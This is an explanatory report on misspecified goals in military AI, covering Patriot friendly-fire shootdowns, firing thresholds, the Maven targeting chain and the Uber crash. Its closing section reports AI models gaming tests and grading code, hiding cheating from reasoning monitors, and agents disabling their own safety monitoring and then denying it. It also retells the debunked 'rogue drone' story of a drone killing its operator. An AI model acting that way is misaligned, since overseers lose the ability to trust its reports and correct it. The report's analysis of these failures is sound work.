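# Misspecified goals in military AI and errors that outpace human oversight

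## Goals, authority and oversight in military AI

Military software acts on goals that people have put into terms a machine can process, and those terms can differ from what the people wanted. Suppose an officer orders a patrol drone to keep enemy supply trucks off a mountain road at night. An engineer turns the order into a rule to attack any vehicle above six tonnes that moves on the road between midnight and five. At two in the morning, three tankers carrying drinking water to a village drive along the road, and the drone destroys them. Its sensors measured the vehicles' size correctly, its clock was right, and its software followed the rule exactly.

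This is goal misspecification, a mismatch between what people want a system to achieve and the rule, reward, measure or instruction it actually follows. Here it results in a false engagement, an attack on something that is not a lawful or intended target. If the tankers had belonged to the drone's own army, the military term would be fratricide. The problem is older than machine learning, because anyone who writes a firing rule by hand can leave out a case, but newer software has more places where a goal can be misspecified.

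### How a goal gets into the software

The rule about heavy vehicles is the oldest way to specify a goal. Someone writes down a condition that anyone can read, so a careful reader might have asked about water tankers before the drone flew. But the writer has to foresee everything that will meet the condition.

Engineers can also train a model instead of writing the condition themselves. They might show it thousands of images that analysts have sorted into "enemy truck" and "other", or let it practise in a simulator that awards points for each truck destroyed. The labels or rewards then define the goal. If most of the enemy trucks in the images were driving at night, the model may learn to classify any truck in the dark as an enemy truck, and reading the code would not reveal this rule. A model in the simulator may also learn to collect points by bombing the same wreck repeatedly. Researchers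 call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

A goal can also enter after a system is in service, through the measures commanders use to judge it. Staff cannot measure the disruption of enemy supply from day to day, so they count destroyed trucks as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. A software team that has to show a higher count each week has a reason to lower the confidence the system needs before it flags a vehicle. The count will then rise whether or not enemy supply is disrupted.

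Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take their goals in ordinary prose, which is easy to write but hard to make precise. An officer might type, "List every vehicle that supplies the enemy on this road." If enemy soldiers drink a village's water, a literal reading of that instruction includes the tankers that deliver it. The officer cannot tell which reading the model followed before seeing the list, and even the list may not make it clear.

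### Harm with other causes

Many wrong strikes are not caused by a wrong goal. Suppose the engineer had written a better rule that spared civilian traffic, and the drone had still hit the tankers. The cause could be wrong input data, if the drone's database still listed the tankers as army vehicles a year after the army had sold them. It could be a malfunction, if a bug mixed up two vehicles' records. Or it could be misuse, if an officer knew what the tankers carried and marked them as hostile anyway.

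If a system would still have attacked with accurate inputs, parts that worked as designed and users acting in good faith, the attack points to a wrong goal. Distinguishing this from false inputs, malfunction or misuse matters because the remedies differ. Fresh data would not have protected the tankers under the original rule, for example, while a broken sensor has to be repaired whatever the rule is.

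Real accidents often have more than one cause. The Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 applied a firing rule that was too broad for the situation, and the jet's identification signal had probably also failed. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) writes that outdated data probably caused the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. But if software recommends a target without checking the age of its evidence, its goal is also incompletely specified.

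Outsiders sometimes cannot tell what caused an error. Keating recounts a case that CNN reported in September 2026. During the Iran war, an analyst using AI produced an "entirely false" report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error. CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI. The software may have invented the cargo, accurately summarised a bad source, or answered a badly worded question, and each of these failures needs a different fix.

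### Who decides

The harm a wrong goal does depends on what stands between the software's output and the weapon. A decision-support system recommends or ranks actions, such as targets, for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon needs no such approval. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 describes it as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) also sets out the directive's other categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

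Debate outside the Pentagon mostly uses different terms: "human in the loop," meaning a person must approve each action, and "human on the loop," meaning the system acts unless a person stops it. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones.

The same machine can be classed as having a human in the loop or on the loop. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission alone. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. The degree of autonomy therefore depends on policy as much as on engineering, and policy can change without new hardware.

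These categories are also written instructions, and they too leave gaps. One of the directive's examples of a specific target group is a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against such a formation 20 minutes after reconnaissance has spotted it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the operator's choice still covers any single tank the drones can find in the area. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, while governments continued to disagree about what international law should forbid.

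The labels also don't measure a system's effective authority, which is the degree to which its output determines what happens, regardless of who formally approves it. An officer who checks the evidence and rejects a third of the recommendations is taking advice, while one who approves every recommendation within seconds has handed over the decision, even though the organisation chart is the same in both cases. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system designed to identify Hamas targets.

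Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, has a similar effect. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, points out in Keating's article that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of where the data came from.

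### From detection to strike

The military calls the sequence from finding a target to attacking it the kill chain. Much of the American kill chain now runs through the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data with other intelligence and helps commanders manage targets. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, with Google as a partner, to recognise objects in surveillance imagery automatically. The data company Palantir later took over the work. According to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), the platform now takes in object detection from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, and data on logistics and the state of supplies. It is officially a "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial platform.

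Follow one truck through it:

1. **Detection.** A drone films the road, and a vision model picks the truck out of the video.
2. **Identification.** The software sets the sighting beside satellite images and other intelligence, which helps an analyst judge what the truck is and whose it is. On the screen a yellow outline marks a potential target, and a blue one marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone.
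3. **Ranking.** The truck joins a list of targets, and the software helps to put the list in order of priority.
4. **Approval.** An operator accepts or rejects the target.
5. **Choice of weapon.** Another tool recommends which aircraft and which munition to send.
6. **Strike.** Maven can pass the human decision straight to a weapon system. Some weapons then finish the attack alone. Operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that explodes on its target, gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security.

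A person formally gives approval, but by then software has shaped what that person sees. A truck that the vision model missed won't be on the target list, and the approver won't see evidence that no sensor or database captured. The goal can be misspecified in the labels used to train the vision model, in the weights that rank targets, or in what the weapon recommender minimises, whether that is flying time, munitions use or risk to people nearby.

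Software at the same position in the chain can also prevent errors. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* argues that better recognition could reduce misidentification. It describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. The paper presents fewer civilian deaths as a plausible benefit but gives no measured rate of how often such software helps.

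### American policy and practice in late 2026

American military AI policy in 2026 prioritizes speed. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum that orders the whole military to become an "AI-first" force. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out a series of actions by themselves) for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

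The memorandum tells commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, but AI researchers use the word for how well what a system pursues matches what people want from it. On that usual reading, Hegseth has accepted some goal misspecification in exchange for speed. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy for warships and Marine expeditionary units makes the same trade-off. That strategy would also let an "AI War Council" pre-approve wartime changes to the deployment rules.

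Hegseth's memorandum also sets measures of success. The Pentagon's AI office must track how fast the lead projects deploy and how long their operational cycles take. It must also measure usage and "mission impact" across the AI programme, and those two measures will be the main basis for deciding which efforts keep their funding. The memorandum asks for new commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, and it says officials should remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation. Speed and usage are proxies that are easy to measure but do not show whether a system picked the right targets. Mission impact might show this, depending on its definition, which the memorandum leaves to the AI office.

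Maven is a success when measured by usage. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes the Pentagon research official James Mazol as saying that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. At the same conference, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the campaign against Iran, which is about 340 a day, or roughly one every four minutes. The Marine Corps opened accounts on 1 October to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers, and the Coast Guard is also pursuing the system, according to Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

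Account totals show how widely Maven is used, not how much authority it has, since someone who looks up spare parts counts as a user just as a targeting officer does. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used for analysing data, according to Stanley, quoted by Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. With wider use, a fault that would once have stayed inside one of those systems can now become a common-mode error, one that many units make together because they share the same software, data or rule.

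Finding out who is responsible for Maven has also become harder. The office that runs it became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026 and removed most of its officials' names from its website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons, when asked, would not confirm who directed the programme.

Maven supports decisions that people formally make. Just Security interprets Directive 3000.09 to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons that select their own targets. It found no reports to the contrary, but also no direct Pentagon statement confirming this.

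The Pentagon is nevertheless preparing to field far more autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will add its own component. The military has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon has requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them.

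The Autonomous Warfare Command is not yet operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) is based on a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, although the memo adds that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. According to the memo, the command's approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned capabilities rapidly, at scale and at low cost, while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy lose more money than the United States spends. Cost exchange is another proxy. If a cheap drone destroyed an expensive water tanker by mistake and someone recorded the tanker as an enemy truck, the ratio could improve.

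## Firing rules and the cases they leave out

The American military already had weapons that could fire by themselves before the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Army has had one of them since January 1984, when it fielded Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, counts Patriot among the first American battlefield systems that could kill with little direct human oversight. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the inquiries that followed show in unusual detail how a firing rule can go wrong.

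Commanders want an air-defence battery to shoot down threats and spare friends. Software cannot act on that goal directly, so engineers translate it into things a radar and a computer can measure. The radar finds an object, and the computer links successive sightings into a track with a speed, height and heading. The battery also sends out a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The computer then compares the track with stored descriptions of aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. If the track fits a hostile class, the rules of engagement determine whether the battery may fire. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

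By the end of this process, "friend" means something that sent back a valid code, and "threat" means something that flew like a missile and sent back nothing. Both definitions are proxies that work most of the time, but a friendly jet descending towards its runway with a failed transponder can meet the definition of a threat.

### The threshold for firing

A battery's crew can rarely be certain what they are looking at, so someone has to settle how likely a threat must be before the battery fires. Call the probability that an object is hostile p. Let C_miss be the cost of letting a real threat through, and C_wrong the cost of hitting a friend. Holding fire is a mistake only if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing is a mistake only if the object is friendly, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Firing is the better choice when

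p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

If letting a threat through and hitting a friend are equally bad, the battery should fire at anything more than 50% likely to be hostile. The threshold falls to 10% if letting a threat through is nine times worse, and rises to 90% if hitting a friend is nine times worse. An unreliable interceptor does not change these thresholds as long as it misses friends as often as it misses threats, because the chance of a hit then scales the expected benefit and the expected harm of firing equally.

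Real casualties show how low the threshold can go. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. A timing error in the battery's computer had grown during more than 100 hours of continuous running, according to the congressional audit quoted in The Register's *Patriot missile*. Shooting down a friendly two-seat fighter could kill two people. Someone who counted only lives might therefore set C_miss at 28 and C_wrong at 2, which gives a threshold of 2/30, or about 7%. On those numbers, the battery should fire even at an object that is 13 times as likely to be a friend as an enemy.

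Pilots would have good reason to dispute those numbers. Aircrews who fear their own side's missiles may fly differently or refuse to fly, and shooting down an ally's jet damages the alliance, so C_wrong is larger than the loss of one aircraft's crew. C_miss also varies from shot to shot, and is close to zero for a missile that will hit empty desert. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews let six Iraqi missiles go because of where they were likely to land, a military spokesperson told Boese (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

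How many pilots a barracks is worth is a value judgement that no measurement can settle. Someone makes it before the battle, because the software needs its settings before the first track appears, but often nobody records it as a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. An engineer who widens the range of flight paths that count as a missile has lowered the threshold for firing, whatever the purpose of the change. The formula can also be used to infer the judgement from the threshold. If a battery fires at anything with a 1% chance of being hostile, its threshold implies that missing a threat is 99 times as bad as killing someone on its own side.

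One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A missed warhead might destroy a city, and friendly aircraft would not be in the way at that height. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but crews switched it on against Scuds in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception.

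The formula leaves out the important option of waiting. A few more seconds of tracking may show that an object is turning towards a runway, but they also leave less time to shoot if it isn't.

### Few threats among many friends

The value of p depends on how many threats and friends are in the sky as well as on how well the software tells them apart. Suppose a month of war has 10 real threats and 40,000 friendly tracks, and the battery fires at everything the software classes as hostile and always hits. The software recognises 99% of the threats, so the battery shoots down 9.9 of them on average. The software also mistakes one friendly track in 10,000 for a threat, so the battery shoots down an average of four friends. About 29% of the engagements therefore hit friends.

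| Friendly tracks classed as hostile | Threats hit | Friends hit | Share of engagements that hit friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 | 4 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | 40 | 80% |

In the bottom row, a track that the software has classed as hostile has only a 20% chance of being hostile. That is still well above the 7% threshold that came from counting lives, so a battery using it would keep firing and destroy 40 friendly aircraft to stop ten missiles. Few commanders would knowingly approve that trade, which is a good reason to explain it to them before the war.

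The same software would do much better if it faced more threats. With 1,000 threats and an error rate of one in 1,000, it would again hit 40 friendly aircraft, but they would make up only 4% of the engagements. A trial with many dummy missiles and few friendly aircraft can therefore make a system look far safer than it will be in a war with the opposite mix.

Iraq in 2003 had the opposite mix. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Patriot batteries in the field, about 60 in all, may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. The board pointed out that with so many opportunities, even very unlikely failures could lead to fratricide.

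*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were successful engagements of Iraqi missiles and two were fratricides, which killed three people. The fratricides made up 18% of engagements but only about one in 20,000 flights. The rate therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured per engagement or per flight, and two accidents are too few to estimate either rate reliably.

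### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two British Tornado strike aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The second Tornado had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

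The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a series of contributing causes found by the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. One was the rule by which Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which used their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also faulted the rules of engagement for doing too little to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

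McCarthy's (2013) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, notes that the Army stations Patriots around the world and that each has to recognise missiles with very different flight characteristics. This is probably why the criteria were so broad. Criteria that cover anything that might attack a Patriot anywhere are convenient for a manufacturer with one product to support, but they were a poor description of what might attack this battery that night.

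The Tornado's identification equipment also failed. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF signal, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the Ministry of Defence reports no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The board's best explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. There were procedures for flying with a broken transponder, but the airmen did not know that theirs was broken. Coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It therefore lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have shown a friendly jet returning home.

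The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training covered generic threats more than false alarms. According to the British board, the crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley puts the time available at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but they lead to quite different views of what the crew could have done.

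The two governments emphasised different causes on the same day in May 2004. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American side of the war, blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed procedure. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause.

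Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, doubted that the transponder's failure had been established. He told The Register that the battery's data recorder did not seem to have been running, so nobody could be certain what the crew saw or whether the battery had queried the Tornado properly. He was also puzzled that the jet was classified as an anti-radiation missile. He said the only such missile in the area was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado must have been flying below the speed of sound. The British summary does not explain why the jet's speed did not rule it out as a missile.

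### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that crews would check targets again before any launch. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire while the launchers were on standby. On 2 April, Patriot missiles nonetheless destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

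*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) gives CENTCOM's account of the incident. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the command centre ordered two launches. CENTCOM did not explain in its summary how the operators had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

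Hawley tells it differently in *Patriot Wars*. Radar interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Near the expected intercept point, the interceptor turned on its seeker, which found the F/A-18 instead of a missile.

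These accounts conflict over whether anyone ordered a launch and whether the operators had ever been tracking the jet. Hawley's own 2007 report says the jet was misclassified as a ballistic missile, which is closer to CENTCOM's version. The Defense Science Board cautioned that the data were often too limited to determine exactly what had failed.

If CENTCOM is right, the agreement between the two batteries deserved less weight than it got. If each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 10,000 tracks and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same track only once in 100 million. But if something about that track causes an error in the software they share, the second report adds almost no information.

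In the war's third fratricide incident, a Patriot battery was the target rather than the shooter. Two days after the Tornado's loss, according to The Register, an American F-16 pilot got a warning that the battery's radar had targeted the aircraft, assumed that the radar was Iraqi, and fired a missile at it. The pilot had used a simple rule of thumb, that a radar locking on to you belongs to the enemy. People can misspecify a firing rule without any software, and this one left out the case of a friendly battery targeting an aircraft by mistake.

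Patriot had more false alarms than false engagements. Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, described screens that showed incoming missiles where there was nothing, or where there were American aircraft. Once, a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran into a command post shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The system sometimes corrected the error itself.

### Rule, equipment or training

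A misspecified goal may have been one of several causes of these deaths. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the Tornado's classification and the launch, which points to equipment failure. But even with the transponder dead, narrower classification criteria might have saved the aircraft, and so might a missile crew trained to wait before firing.

The firing rule was also at fault, because a rule has to allow for parts that are known to fail. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq and that many training exercises had already shown the problem. If just one friendly flight in a hundred had failed to answer, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights over the whole war, compared with nine engagements of enemy missiles. Silence would then usually have meant a friendly aircraft, yet the rule treated it as a sign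 of hostility. The broken transponder was an equipment fault, but the decision to rely so heavily on transponders was part of how the Army had specified the goal.

According to Hawley, the Army also knew from operational tests that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors and never tested that assumption. Hawley's wider criticism of how the Army prepared its crews concerns human review more than the firing rule.

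Whether misspecification explains the F/A-18 case depends on which account is right. In Hawley's later version, the false missile track was a bad input, but the launch itself was a clear case of misspecification, because an officer gave an instruction that meant one thing to people but had a different effect on a machine in automatic mode. CENTCOM's version involves a classification error that nobody has publicly explained.

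The best evidence that the goal was wrong comes from the Defense Science Board's remarks on the whole system. The board called Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software a poor match for the war. The system ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust it. That design would make sense under heavy missile attack, when threats are plentiful and hesitation is dangerous, but in Iraq a battery might see thousands of friendly aircraft for each enemy target. The board wanted operators to have more control. It also called for a repair of Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and better links between air-defence systems, since a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Army made changes after 2003, mainly to training and to who could authorise a launch.

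A more cautious rule would also have carried risk. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none killed anyone or did any damage. The board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. If stricter criteria had let one missile through to a crowded barracks, it could have killed many more people than the two shootdowns did.

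### A car that waited to brake

A threshold can also be too high. For a self-driving car, a false alarm means braking hard for no reason, and Uber's engineers made a considerable effort to avoid this. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, reconstructed what the software had done.

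The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. But Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It alternated between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time the label changed, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict the object's path. It therefore failed to detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing in front of the car.

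The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, because false alarms had been a problem and Uber wanted to avoid needless violent manoeuvres. The car sounded a warning and began to slow only 0.2 seconds before impact.

An unnecessary stop does far less harm than a death, so the formula would have the car brake even when a collision is fairly unlikely. The one-second delay instead postponed braking. That made sense only if the safety driver could be relied on to brake in time, and the driver had been looking at a phone. Investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. But no sensor had failed, and the software had followed its design,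 so the case for misspecification is stronger here than for either Patriot shootdown. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

### The Red Sea and Kuwait

More recent shootdowns look similar from a distance, but what investigators have established about them does not support blaming automation.

On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two Navy F/A-18F fighters over the Red Sea and fired missiles at them, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Nobody was killed or seriously hurt. Task & Purpose reports that Navy investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and concluded that action at several levels could have prevented it. A Navy statement quoted by Janes cites too little joint training between the cruiser and its carrier group, a lack of "forceful backup" among the cruiser's crew, and poor cohesion across the group.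 The group had entered the Red Sea only about a week earlier and had just carried out its first strike on Houthi positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists many contributing problems, some of them systemic. The Navy's statement does not attribute the launch to an automatic firing rule.

Much less is public about the shootdowns in Kuwait. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E strike aircraft during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* also attributes the three losses to friendly fire.

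Some commentators quickly blamed a machine. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait*, which treated the shootdown as a warning about AI, claimed a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, although the investigation had yet to report. Other evidence points to a pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, and Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that experts who studied images of the incident reached a similar view about at least one of the three jets. Neither government has confirmed this. As of late September, public information did not fully explain why anyone mistook the F-15Es for Iranian aircraft.

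The newest case is a day old. CENTCOM has confirmed that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). That wording is consistent with a pilot's misjudgement, a faulty identification signal or a bad rule in the targeting software.

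## What trained systems pursue instead of the intended goal

The British investigators of the Tornado's loss could identify a rule that was too broad, but a trained model often has no such rule to find. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program gradually adjusts so that the model earns more reward or matches more of its labelled examples. Engineers choose the reward and the examples but not the weights, and very different weights can score equally well in training.

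Older hazard analysis methods do not suit trained systems well. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods work best when somebody has explicitly programmed the objectives and a broken part causes the accident. A trained system pursues a learned goal, and it can cause harm while "operating exactly as it was trained".

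Reward hacking results from a flawed reward, as with the model that repeatedly bombs the same wreck for points. But a model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, if that goal earned just as much reward in training as the intended one. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the model then pursues that goal in new conditions, where it no longer matches the intended one.

### Scoring points without finishing the race

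*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case of reward hacking, in which OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually shifts towards whatever scored well. Human players understand that the point is to finish quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a boat collecting targets would also be racing.

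In a boat-racing game, a program found a lagoon where three targets reappeared shortly after a boat hit them. It learned to steer in a circle and hit all three just as they came back. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players. The score had been a reasonable proxy for racing until the program learned to earn points in the lagoon without racing.

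Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a military example. Commanders want fewer enemy fighters in an area, so they reward a system for reducing the gunfire that its microphones detect. The system starts to attack building sites and fireworks because they are also loud. The scenario comes from an advocacy group and has not been tested experimentally. A competent engineer would probably notice this problem, but might not notice that the system could earn the same reward with less effort by destroying the microphones.

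Current language models can learn to interfere with the tests used to judge their work. Companies train them on programming tasks and reward code that passes automatic tests, so a model can earn the reward either by solving the task or by tampering with the test, which is called reward hacking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it returned the correct answer that the grading software had already calculated and tampered with the timing. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks and in 30% on another, where the model could see exactly how the scoring worked. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time. The model could therefore identify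 the intended goal correctly, but this did not stop it from reward hacking.

Penalising a model for signs of misbehaviour can teach it to hide them. Baker and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied a model that cheated on coding tests and wrote openly about its plans in its step-by-step reasoning. To discourage the cheating, they penalised reasoning that revealed such a plan. The model kept cheating but mostly stopped writing about it.

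These problems continued in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to learn about the test's scoring. In October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent in finishing their work, but it had no satisfying explanation. The October cases may not be reward hacking in the strict sense, since nobody has established what training had rewarded. They still matter to a commander, because an agent ordered to clear a backlog of targets would do serious damage if it treated a slow legal check as part of the backlog, whatever led it to do so.

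### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The events in a famous military story about reward hacking never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, trainers rewarded a simulated drone for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final say over each attack. The operator's refusals kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

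Newspapers around the world reported this as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Because there was no drone or simulation, the story is not evidence of how often trained systems behave like this.

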